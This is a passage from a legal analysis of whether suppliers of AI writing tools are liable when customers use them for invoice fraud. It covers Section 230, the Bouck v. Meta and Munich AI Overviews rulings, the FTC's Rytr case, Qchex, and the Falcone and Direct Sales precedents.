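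Even when the fraudster is convicted, victims usually recover little. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that federal courts had ordered offenders to pay $33.9 billion in restitution over three years, while prosecutors collected $2.95 billion, or about 9 percent as much. That percentage is only a rough guide to what fraud victims recover, because the orders cover all federal crimes and some of the money came from older orders. Prosecutors considered $100 billion of the $110 billion then outstanding uncollectible. At 9 percent, the six firms would get back about $10,800 of their $120,000, or $1,800 each, and only if prosecutors convicted the user.

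Freezing the money early works much better, but the $679 million that banks froze at the FBI's request in 2025 was only about 3 percent of all losses reported to the bureau that year. Freezing is also poorly suited to false invoices, because a firm that has paid one thinks it has settled its bill. It may not learn of the fraud until the real vendor asks for the money weeks later, and by then the receiving account is probably empty.

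Supporters of holding only the fraudster liable can reply that a fraudster's inability to pay doesn't make the AI supplier blameworthy. Burglars often can't pay their victims either, and nobody holds the ladder manufacturer liable. If victims deserve compensation, a public fund or the banks could provide it. This is a good answer when the supplier did nothing wrong, but it gives no reason to excuse a supplier that was at fault.

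Defenders of this rule can also argue that the better remedy is to catch more of the users who commit fraud, and that suppliers are well placed to help because they hold account details and logs. Liability based on what a company knew might even tempt it to keep fewer logs. That risk is real, but a company with complete immunity has less reason to read its logs. A legislature could deal with the risk of companies keeping fewer logs by requiring them to keep records for a fixed time.

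### The user position in the four variants

Holding only the user liable is reasonable in variant A because nobody at either supplier had a reason to suspect this customer, though the six defrauded firms will probably bear most of the loss. The result is the same in variant C, since the developer never saw the requests. The user is harder to find there because no company has an account record or a log.

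This position doesn't cover Variant D. The seller advertised the tool for fake invoices, so it would be punished for its own conduct, and even the White House's proposal wouldn't clearly prevent that. The practical difficulty is that a seller of fraud tools may be as anonymous and broke as its customers.

Variant B is the hard case for this position. Under a strict version, the deployer owes nothing because it never joined the fraud, even if it keeps collecting the subscription and leaves the complaints unread. A looser version would treat continuing to provide the service after clear warnings as taking part in the fraud. But then the user is no longer the only one liable, and a court has to decide how clear the warnings must be.

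## Checking whether platform immunity covers text a model wrote

A supplier that was at fault may still be immune. In the United States, the main immunity to check is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from most civil claims over what their users post. Under Section 230, someone libelled on Facebook has to sue the person who wrote the post, not Facebook. Congress passed the law long before software could write convincing text, and courts haven't settled whether it covers text that a model generates. The White House's proposal to shield developers would be a separate protection.

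### The three conditions for immunity

A defendant is immune under Section 230 if three things are true:

1. It provides or uses an *interactive computer service*. This covers almost anything that lets many people reach a server, including websites, email services and the deployer's app.
2. The claim treats it as the *publisher or speaker* of some information.
3. *Another* "information content provider" supplied that information.

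An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A text can therefore have several providers, and a service that helps create it loses immunity for that text even if a user did most of the work.

The email service that carried the 3,000 reminders in the invented case easily meets all three conditions because it wrote none of the text. The deployer clearly meets only the first.

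For the second condition, courts look at where the defendant's duty comes from. A duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on being a publisher, whereas a duty to take down harmful posts does. Courthouse News' *Meta remains on the hook in false advertising suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Oakland let plaintiffs sue Meta for breach of contract over scam ads, because Meta's published standards promised to remove content that defrauds people. The six firms can't sue on that basis because they never had a contract with the deployer. They could argue instead that their complaint is about an account the deployer should have closed, not about words it published. Courts have often rejected this argument when the defendant is a social network, because deciding who may post is part of publishing. The argument is stronger against a writing app, which shows the text only to the person who asked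 for it.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so prosecutors could charge a supplier that knowingly joined a fraud, whatever the answer to these questions. It does apply to state-law negligence claims, the kind the six firms would probably bring.

### The material contribution test

Most of the dispute is about the third condition, and the leading case on it is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. The website matched people looking for roommates, and required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children before they could use it. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* recounts that they had to choose their answers from a drop-down menu. Fair housing groups sued the site for discrimination. The court held that a service helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the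 content unlawful. The site therefore had no immunity for its compulsory questions, but it kept its immunity for a comments box where users could write whatever they liked.

The court also said that a website stays immune when it corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length. But it loses its immunity if it deletes the word "not" from a user's message that someone "did not steal the artwork", because that edit makes the message libellous.

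The number of words a service contributes is therefore a poor guide to whether it has immunity. This is a problem for the six firms because, although the app may have written 95 percent of each reminder, the user supplied the false parts, the name and the account number.

### Is the model a co-author?

The simplest argument against immunity is that the model wrote the sentences, so nobody else "provided" them. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it doesn't protect a company whose chatbot is the speaker. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though his remark isn't binding. On this view it doesn't matter that the user asked for the text, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in part" for creating content as a provider of it. A ghostwriter is likewise partly responsible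 for a text even when the client says what to write.

The argument for immunity is that the model only puts the user's information into another form. A good precedent is *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), which also involved fraud. Honest locksmiths complained that search engines had turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map, making the scammers look local. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held the search engines immune because they had used a neutral algorithm to translate someone else's false information into a picture, and had treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. A deployer could make the same argument about a payment reminder its model wrote. The statute also covers providers of tools that "digest" or "translate" content, which sounds at least a bit like what a language model does.

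I find neither argument convincing for every kind of generated text, because a model often adds a good deal to a request, unlike a pin on a map, which adds nothing to the address.

 

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley make the general point in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). Two of them are computer scientists by training and the third is a law professor, and they conclude that whether Section 230 applies depends heavily on how a system produces its text. They oppose blanket immunity for AI, but they also doubt that one answer will fit every system. The invented case shows why. The same app could do any of these things:

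| What the app does | Who wrote the words | Who supplied the falsehood | Is the deployer immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the user's reminder into 3,000 emails | User | User | Very probably |
| Corrects the user's grammar | Nearly all the user | User | Probably |
| Composes a reminder from one line giving the vendor's name and the new account number | App | User | Unsettled |
| Does the same, and adds that the vendor "has moved to a new banking partner" | App | Both | Probably not |

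The last row is quite realistic. Language models tend to fill gaps with plausible detail, and a made-up reason for the new account is the kind of detail that stops a clerk from phoning the vendor. Here the app has added its own false statement, much like the website that deleted "not". A court would need the logs to tell the last two rows apart, since the finished emails don't show whether the user or the app supplied the detail about the banking partner.

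Henderson and colleagues also warn that courts will influence how companies design their systems. If immunity covers copied text but not text a model composes, a supplier has a reason to make its app fill in stock templates. That might reduce libel, but it would do little to prevent false invoices, since a template with the wrong account number works well enough.

A deployer that rents its model can also argue that the text came from "another" provider, because the developer's model wrote it. But a deployer usually writes instructions that shape what the model produces, and a court could easily treat that as helping to develop the text.

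### Fraud cases against Google and Meta

In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a woman sued over ads for mobile phone subscriptions that had led to charges she hadn't authorized. She alleged that Google knew fraud was common in that business, but that its Keyword Tool still suggested "free ringtone" to advertisers who typed "ringtone". A federal judge in California held Google immune because the tool was neutral and advertisers were free to ignore its suggestions.

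A user can also accept or reject a chatbot's draft, so *Goddard* seems to help suppliers. But the Keyword Tool suggested only a couple of words, and the advertiser still had to write the ad. Recent suits against Meta concern tools that allegedly wrote part of the ad.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire whose name and likeness appeared in fraudulent cryptocurrency ads on Facebook from 2019, brought the earliest of these cases. Goldman recounts in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* that a California state court dismissed the case in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. After the case moved to federal court, a judge refused in 2024 to dismiss it entirely, because Meta's part in generating and optimizing the ads raised questions of fact. According to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, the case has reached discovery, in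 which the parties must hand over evidence.

*Bouck v. Meta* is closer to the invented case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces Judge Richard Seeborg's order of 24 March 2026, which describes the scam. Ads on Facebook and Instagram promised large returns and led people to WhatsApp groups, where scammers promoted shares in a Chinese penny stock. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the ads' text and images. Seeborg accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced the language without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta", and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

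On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread similar ads. Under these two rulings, a platform is immune when it spreads a fraudster's ad but may not be when it helps write one. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that, on one reading, any newly generated text falls outside the immunity. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thinks the ruling against Meta should worry "a lot of boardrooms".

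*Bouck* has limits as a precedent, though. Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so nobody has established what Meta's tool wrote. The alleged text also included false promises about investments, whereas a payment reminder can be false only in the details the user typed. And other trial judges are free to disagree with Seeborg.

Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June, under a 1998 federal statute that bars certain state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying securities. The plaintiffs' argument that Meta had helped write the ads got them past Section 230 but brought their claims under this statute. Goldman reports that another judge dismissed two similar suits against Meta for the same reason on 17 July. The six firms wouldn't have this problem, since they were paying invoices, not buying shares.

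A further ruling makes Section 230 less valuable even to a company that may be entitled to its immunity. On 10 August a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's appeals in litigation that includes a suit by California. Judge Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, held that the panel had no jurisdiction to hear an appeal at that stage from a refusal of Section 230 immunity. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that this turns an immunity from being sued into only a defence against liability. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes a similar complaint for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The ruling would hurt small deployers most, because they might settle cases they would eventually have won.

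### Chatbot cases

No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a 3 August 2026 note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says courts have yet to tackle whether the statute protects generative AI.

One reason is that AI companies don't always raise Section 230. On 24 July, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) let an activist sue Google for defamation over false claims by its AI, including that he had a criminal record. Google sought dismissal on the grounds of damages, publication and its state of mind, but not Section 230. OpenAI won an earlier defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, without relying on it either. Tran suggests that a company which can win on other grounds has little reason to risk a bad precedent. But Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*,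 reports that OpenAI did invoke the statute in 2025 against the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. So companies haven't given up on the argument, and leaving it out of other cases doesn't mean they concede that it would fail.

### Free speech as a defence

A supplier without statutory immunity may turn to the First Amendment, but it's not clear that a model's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another suit over a teenager's death, the court let the chatbot company assert its users' right to receive speech, but according to the National Law Review it wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech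 Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Companies raise the same defence against laws that regulate AI tools. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging a Minnesota law that lets the state fine companies $500,000 per violation for enabling AI-generated nude images of real people. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited too long to sue. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later.

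Even if generated text is speech, the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or speech that is integral to a crime. The Supreme Court applied the second rule in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), and in 2003 it let Illinois sue fundraisers who had allegedly deceived donors about where their money went. The user in the invented case therefore has no free-speech defence for the reminders.

The supplier is in a different position because it produces the same sentences for honest customers. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. A bookseller facing that risk would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. A deployer could make the same objection to automatic liability for every fraudulent letter its app writes. The objection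 is much weaker if the supplier knew about the fraud, and it doesn't help a seller who advertises fake invoices.

### The European safe harbour and the Munich ruling

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online intermediaries, protects companies that store information provided by their users. Such a host isn't liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about the content, or if it removes the content promptly after finding out. For damages claims, a host can also lose the protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Courts can still order a host to stop an infringement.

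So notice matters far more in Europe than in the United States, where courts have held since the 1990s that a service keeps its Section 230 immunity even after someone complains. In variant B, two complaints could end a host's protection under the Digital Services Act if they were specific enough, but would not affect its immunity under Section 230.

The European protection has the same gap for generated text, since it covers information "provided by" a user. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were Google's own statements. A publishing house and a related company had complained that when their shop's name was searched with the German word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and accused them of subscription traps. The AI had apparently confused them with other businesses.

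The court reasoned that the overview used its own words and structure, that it contained claims found on none of the linked pages, and that only Google could influence the algorithms. It also pointed out that people harmed by such a claim would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the people who wrote the linked pages had never made it. Google therefore couldn't rely on Article 6. The court also gave Google's free-speech argument little weight, since the opinion came from an algorithm and mainly served Google's business.

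Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, remarks that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. The ruling is only an interim injunction from a regional court, and *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that Google planned to appeal. The injunction awards no damages. It requires Google to stop making the claims, a remedy that doesn't depend on fault under German law.

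Much of the reasoning applies to a writing app, which also composes sentences in its own words. But the user in the invented case supplies the false account number, unlike the person searching for the publisher, who hadn't supplied the false claim. The six firms also have someone else to sue, at least in theory. The ruling would fit best if the app had made up the new banking partner.

### Which variants get past immunity

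Variant D is the easiest case. The seller's advertisements are its own words, and a tool designed for fake invoices isn't neutral, so the seller has no plausible claim to immunity. The developer in variant C probably has none either, because the user ran the model on a private computer without any service from the developer, and a lawsuit over the model would be about the developer's own product.

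Whether the deployer is immune in variants A and B is unsettled in the United States. Both raise the same authorship question because the app composed the reminders, and the deployer's best argument is that everything false in them came from the user. Recent cases trend against immunity for newly written text, but no appeals court has confirmed this. In variant B, the firms can also argue that their claim rests on the account the deployer kept open, not on the text. In Europe, the deployer in either variant would struggle to show that it merely stored what the user provided.

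If immunity doesn't apply, the case can continue, but the six firms would still have to prove that the supplier owed them a duty, was sufficiently at fault and caused their loss. In variant A, where nobody had reason to suspect the customer, a deployer without immunity could still win.

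## Treating a writing tool as a means of deception: the Rytr case

In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, charged Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, over a feature that wrote customer reviews. Rytr settled, and the FTC made the settlement final that December but cancelled it a year later. No court ruled on the case, but the arguments on both sides apply directly to a writing app whose customers commit fraud.

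### What the FTC alleged

Rytr's app had 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr had offered one of them, "Testimonial & Review", since April 2021. The user picked a language and a tone, typed a few keywords, and got up to three draft reviews to copy. A $29-a-month subscription included unlimited output.

The FTC objected that the drafts contained details the user had not supplied. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the app produced a review in which a dog owner said their pet now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about a roof inspection and got a review in the voice of a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years. Anyone who posted drafts like these unchanged would almost certainly be lying.

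The FTC also pointed to the number of reviews some subscribers generated. According to Rytr's records, 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each, 114 more than 1,000, and 24 more than 10,000. In December 2022 one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, or about 1,260 a day. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC didn't allege that anyone had posted any of these reviews, and this omission later weakened its case the most.

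It brought two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices:

- *Means and instrumentalities*: a company that gives others the means to deceive the public breaks the law too. Rytr had allegedly given its subscribers the means to write false reviews.
- *Unfairness*: a practice is unfair if it does consumers substantial harm, or probably will, and they have no reasonable way to avoid it. The practice is still lawful if its benefits to consumers or competition are greater than the harm. The FTC argued that shoppers can't tell fake reviews from real ones, and that the feature had little or no legitimate use.

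The legal position of Rytr's customers was much clearer. About five weeks earlier, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*, the FTC had issued rules banning businesses from buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. Going after the toolmaker was new. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* attributes the case's novelty to the theory of liability rather than the AI.

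### The settlement

The FTC voted three to two to approve the final order, which barred Rytr from advertising or selling any service dedicated to or promoted as generating consumer reviews or testimonials. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials* adds that Rytr had to report on its compliance for twenty years. Rytr could keep its other use cases, so a subscriber could presumably still have asked the general assistant for a review.

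Three consumer and privacy groups asked the FTC to also make Rytr restrict output when a user's prompts were clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC (2024) declined, saying the ban was broad enough. It assured critics in the technology industry that it was not treating every review generator as illegal, and pointed to the subscribers who had generated thousands of reviews.

The FTC's best evidence was about volume, but its remedy, oddly, removed the feature for everyone, including someone who wanted help with one review of a plumber. The order also left open what a supplier should do about a single account with an implausible pattern of use, which is the problem in variant B.

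### The dissents

Two Republican commissioners voted against the case from the start. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) discusses the "means and instrumentalities" theory of liability, which goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). In that case, a manufacturer sold clothing falsely labelled as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, so the manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody. The Supreme Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

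Ferguson sorted most later cases into two groups. In some, the product was deceptive in itself or had no purpose except breaking the law, such as the punch boards that manufacturers made for shops to run illegal lotteries. In others, the supplier wrote misleading sales material that someone down the chain repeated to consumers, as in pyramid schemes. He argued that Rytr's feature fitted neither group because an honest customer could use it to draft an honest review. He added that if a possible dishonest use were enough, the makers of pencils, paper and word processors would be breaking the law too.

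He accepted that a supplier of an ordinary product can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. His main example was *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963). A clockmaker licensed its famous name to another company, which used it to make buyers think the clockmaker had made the clocks. The clockmaker knew this and did nothing, and its knowledge made an ordinary trademark licence a means of fraud.

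Ferguson is not entirely consistent about how much knowledge he would require. He states the test as "knows, or has reason to know", but concludes that the government must at least show that the defendant "knew" it was taking part. The difference could decide the outcome in variant B if nobody at the deployer read the complaints.

Holyoak (2024) addressed unfairness in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objecting that the FTC had no evidence that any draft had reached a consumer and had assumed users would post drafts without editing them. She took Rytr's offer of up to three versions as a sign that it expected users to compare and choose. Even an inaccurate draft could be useful. For example, a dog owner who reads an invented line about shedding might remember that her dog has been shedding more and put that in her review.

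### Why the FTC cancelled the order

By December 2025 Ferguson was the FTC's chairman. He and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner who took part, voted 2-0 to set the order aside. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they listed three situations in which courts and the FTC have accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory:

1. *Deceptive material*: the supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
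2. *Inherently deceptive product*: the product or service is deceptive in itself.
3. *Knowledge*: the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The commissioners wrote that Rytr hadn't created any deceptive material. Its customers might have used the tool to do so, but the FTC hadn't alleged that anyone had created and used a false review.

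The missing evidence of use is a good reason, but the point about authorship is much weaker. Rytr's app, not the customer, made up the shiny coat. Three months later, in *Bouck v. Meta*, Judge Seeborg treated such text as the toolmaker's own creation. He was ruling on Section 230, so the two decisions don't conflict legally. Still, it would be strange to treat a company as the author of generated text when it claims immunity but not when a regulator accuses it of deception.

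The commissioners reasoned that a product with a legitimate use can't be inherently deceptive, and that the FTC had acknowledged in its original complaint that the tool could produce an editable first draft. That is a generous reading, because in the paragraph they cite, the FTC wrote only that the app produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. The argument about first drafts comes from the dissents. Still, the FTC had offered little to support its claim that the feature had almost no honest use.

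The closest question was whether Rytr knew about any deception. The usage records showed that some people had generated thousands of reviews, but the FTC never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they were using the reviews to deceive anyone.

The unfairness charge failed for similar reasons. Section 5 covers practices that are *likely* to cause substantial injury, so the FTC didn't have to find an injured shopper. But the commissioners concluded that the agency hadn't alleged enough facts to show that such injury was even likely. They also faulted it for dismissing the feature's benefits without evidence, when saving people time is itself a benefit.

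The commissioners also had a policy reason. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commissioners reasoned that an order that isn't based on a legal violation protects nobody, so the burden it puts on innovation is undue.

The policy reason therefore depends on the legal one, and wouldn't obviously justify cancelling an order against an AI company that had broken the law. It does explain why the FTC reopened a case that Rytr had already settled. *Rewriting Rytr*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, calls the order an obvious choice for cancellation given the earlier dissents, and notes that the FTC's legal analysis largely repeats them.

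The Action Plan instructs agencies, so a judge deciding a case about a writing tool can ignore it. The FTC's legal reasoning deserves more attention, but it doesn't bind courts either. The FTC reversed its position when its membership changed, and it could do so again.

### Was the original complaint right?

The consumer group Consumer Reports (2024) supported the settlement because it thought the service's likely use was to produce misleading reviews, with foreseeable harm to consumers. This argument is strongest when applied to the review feature alone. An app can write a good business letter from a few facts, but a review is supposed to describe someone's experience, and this feature made up reviews after asking users for almost no details of that experience.

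The volume strengthens the argument, because nobody has used enough replica handbags to write 39,200 honest reviews in a month. There are a few innocent explanations, such as filling a test website with dummy text, but it seems much more likely that the subscriber meant to post the reviews.

We can't infer much about the feature's other users from its heaviest ones. As Holyoak pointed out, the FTC didn't give figures for people who generated fewer reviews, so the 630 subscribers who generated more than 100 could have been most of the feature's users or a tiny fraction of them. Without those figures, it's hard to say that the feature had almost no honest use.

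The commissioners were probably right that the complaint was inadequate as written, but the same facts might have supported a better one. The FTC could have alleged that Rytr kept serving its 24 heaviest users despite having reason to know what they were doing. It would then have needed to trace some of their drafts to reviews posted online. Such a case would have fitted the knowledge situation, and the natural remedy would have been the limits on bulk use that the consumer groups had asked for.

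### A cheque-writing website with much stronger evidence

An earlier case shows what the FTC can do when it has evidence of harm. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), Judge McKeown, writing for the Ninth Circuit, upheld a ruling against the operators of Qchex, a website that created cheques and sent them by post or email. Users needed a name, an email address and bank account details to open an account. Those details were easy to find, so fraudsters could use Qchex to write cheques on other people's accounts.

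Over six years, Qchex froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques totalling over $402 million, more than half the value of all the cheques drawn through the site. Qchex received hundreds of letters and thousands of phone calls about unauthorized cheques, and its president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the beginning.

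Qchex also had an obvious way to reduce the fraud, which was to verify that users controlled the bank accounts they named. In 2005 it started paying a few cents into a new user's account and asking the user to report the exact amount. But it verified only one bank account per user, and it exempted many existing customers and all emailed cheques. It stopped verifying accounts this way in 2006, when its payment processor ended their contract.

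An AI company would recognise two of Qchex's defences. Qchex argued that users created the cheques, because nothing happened without their input. McKeown answered that, by this logic, publishers don't create books, since authors have to supply the content. Qchex also argued that criminals already had many victims' bank details, so those victims would have had trouble anyway. She held that a company that helped cause substantial injury can't defend itself by saying someone else would have harmed the same people.

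If other courts agree, a supplier facing an FTC unfairness case would gain little by arguing that the fraudster could have used a rival app. A victim suing for damages would still have to answer that argument under the but-for test.

McKeown based liability on Qchex's own conduct in creating and delivering unverified cheques, and took no position on whether the FTC Act covers aiding and abetting. She also held that it was enough for the injury to be a predictable consequence of what Qchex did, so the FTC didn't need to prove actual knowledge of the harm. The court upheld an order requiring Qchex to give up $535,358 in revenue and stop creating or delivering cheques without proper verification.

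| | Qchex | Rytr | Deployer in variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Cheques | Draft reviews | Payment reminders |
| Who sent it to the victim | Qchex | The user, if anyone | The user |
| Evidence of harm | Nearly 155,000 cheques from accounts later frozen for fraud | None alleged | Six firms lost $120,000 |
| Warning signs | Thousands of complaints | Very heavy use by some subscribers | Two complaints and 300 vendor names |
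| What it could have checked | Whether the user controlled the bank account | Whether the volume was plausible | Whether the user worked for the vendors |
| Honest uses | Few that banks didn't serve better | Disputed | Many |

Rytr's position was much better than Qchex's on nearly every row. It couldn't have checked whether a subscriber had used the dog shampoo, although it could have capped the number of reviews. The deployer in variant B falls between the two. Fraud isn't a large share of its business, so a court would have no good reason to treat the whole app as an unfair practice. But the harm is real, and the deployer was told about it.

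### The proposed rule on helping impersonators

The FTC has also considered writing the means-and-instrumentalities theory into a rule. Since 2024, its impersonation rule has banned posing as a government body or a business, which covers the user in the invented case. An earlier draft would also have banned providing the means for impersonation. According to *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*, a law firm's alert, the FTC's standard example was someone who makes and sells fake Internal Revenue Service badges. But the draft didn't mention whether the supplier had to know about the impersonation, and commenters warned that it would make innocent suppliers strictly liable, so the FTC dropped the provision.

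The FTC tried again in March 2024, when its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed liability for anyone who supplies goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that they will be used for impersonation. Valuation Review reports that the FTC gave AI platforms that create images, video or text as an example of suppliers that might be covered.

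Technology companies and their investors objected. Trade groups argued that the provision would require companies to police misuse of their products, at considerable cost, and would discourage useful new tools. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's claim that the rule would create no compliance costs. The FTC said Section 5 already made this conduct illegal, so the rule wouldn't change what was lawful. In December 2024, the FTC decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time" (Federal Register, 2024).

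The rule would have mattered to victims even if it wouldn't have changed what was lawful. Private parties can't sue under Section 5, so the six firms would have to rely on the FTC. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of getting money back for victims in federal court, but the FTC can still seek money for them there when someone violates a specific rule.

The FTC returned to the subject on 24 September 2026, this time asking for comments on whether to update the impersonation rule to address platforms' role in these scams (FTC, 2026). MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) describes the request as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step taken before an agency proposes a rule. The FTC was concerned about search engines, social networks and online marketplaces that profit from optimizing ads whether or not the advertiser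 is legitimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's complaint that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

A rule like this might cover an AI tool that improves ads on a social network. It probably wouldn't cover the deployer in the invented case, because that deployer places no ads and earns the same subscription fee whether or not anyone pays the invoices.

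### The three situations in the invented case

In variant A, none of the three situations applies. The reminders would be true if the real vendors sent them, the app has many honest uses, and nobody has given the deployer a reason to suspect this customer. The deceptive-material situation would be closer to applying if the app made up a reason for the new bank details, such as a move to another bank. But the commissioners who cancelled the Rytr order might see even the invented reason as the customer's doing.

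The theory fits Variant B fairly well on knowledge, because the complaints could supply what was missing in Rytr's case, a report that a customer had actually used the tool to deceive someone. Much depends on how specific the complaints are. If a vendor forwards a fake reminder with the vendor's name on it, the deployer can search its logs for that name and would find the other 299. A general complaint that scammers use the app gives the deployer very little to search for. Even with a specific complaint, the theory would cover only the reminders that the app wrote after the deployer received it.

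The FTC could also bring an unfairness case in variant B, and it wouldn't matter much that the victims are firms, since Qchex's victims included businesses as large as Goldman Sachs. The FTC would find it harder to show that the firms couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss. Someone whose account Qchex's users drained had no chance to approve the cheque, whereas each of the six firms chose to pay and could have phoned the vendor first. The FTC would argue that a convincing false reminder kept the firms from making an informed choice.

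The result would also depend on which practice the FTC challenged. It would have a much stronger case against continuing to serve an account after a specific, credible complaint, which has almost no benefits, than against offering to write payment reminders, which has large ones.

In variant D, the seller might argue that its tool isn't inherently deceptive, because a customer could write honest invoices with it. That argument wouldn't help much, since the seller's advertisements show that it knew what customers wanted the tool for. If it also supplied templates in the names of real companies, it would be providing deceptive material as well. The FTC could therefore act against this seller even on the narrow reading it used to clear Rytr.

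## Deciding what a supplier must know or intend

The FTC's theory covers a supplier that had "reason to know" what a customer was doing, but the six firms can't sue under it. They would have to rely mainly on secondary liability or negligence, and a prosecutor charging the deployer would also need secondary liability. American courts have debated for over a century how much the seller of a lawful product must know about a buyer's wrongdoing, or want it to happen, before sharing liability for it.

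### Sugar and morphine

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), a U.S. Supreme Court case, prosecutors had charged five dealers in sugar, yeast or cans with joining a conspiracy of distillers. Some of the dealers' goods had ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York. Some of the dealers probably knew where their goods were going, and one had refused a distiller credit because "your business is too risky". But a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the Court held that nobody can join one without knowing it exists. A dealer could know that a customer ran a still without knowing that he had agreed with others to run several, so the dealers went free.

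In *Falcone*, the Court declined to decide anything beyond conspiracy, and prosecutors hadn't charged the dealers with aiding and abetting illegal distilling. The decision therefore doesn't give suppliers a licence to sell ordinary goods to criminals.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a company that sold drugs by mail. One of its customers, Dr John Tate, practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets in a little over two years, well over 150 times the morphine an average doctor would have needed in that time.

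Direct Sales never met Tate, but it encouraged him to buy. It offered 50 percent discounts on narcotics and once used a red sticker to suggest that he order ahead to get them. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. The company stopped listing packs of 5,000 tablets but went on selling packs of 500 and 1,000 at a discount.

The Court reasoned that what a large order proves depends on the goods. Anyone may buy sugar, so a large order for it proves little about the buyer's plans. But the law tightly restricted morphine, so a similarly large order could be conclusive evidence that the seller knew of the buyer's illegal purpose. The seller also had to intend to further the crime. The Court inferred that intent from the company's long encouragement of the buyer and from profits that the company knew could come only from illegal sales.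 In a footnote, it allowed that someone who keeps selling to a known criminal without encouraging him may have "fairly broad latitude".

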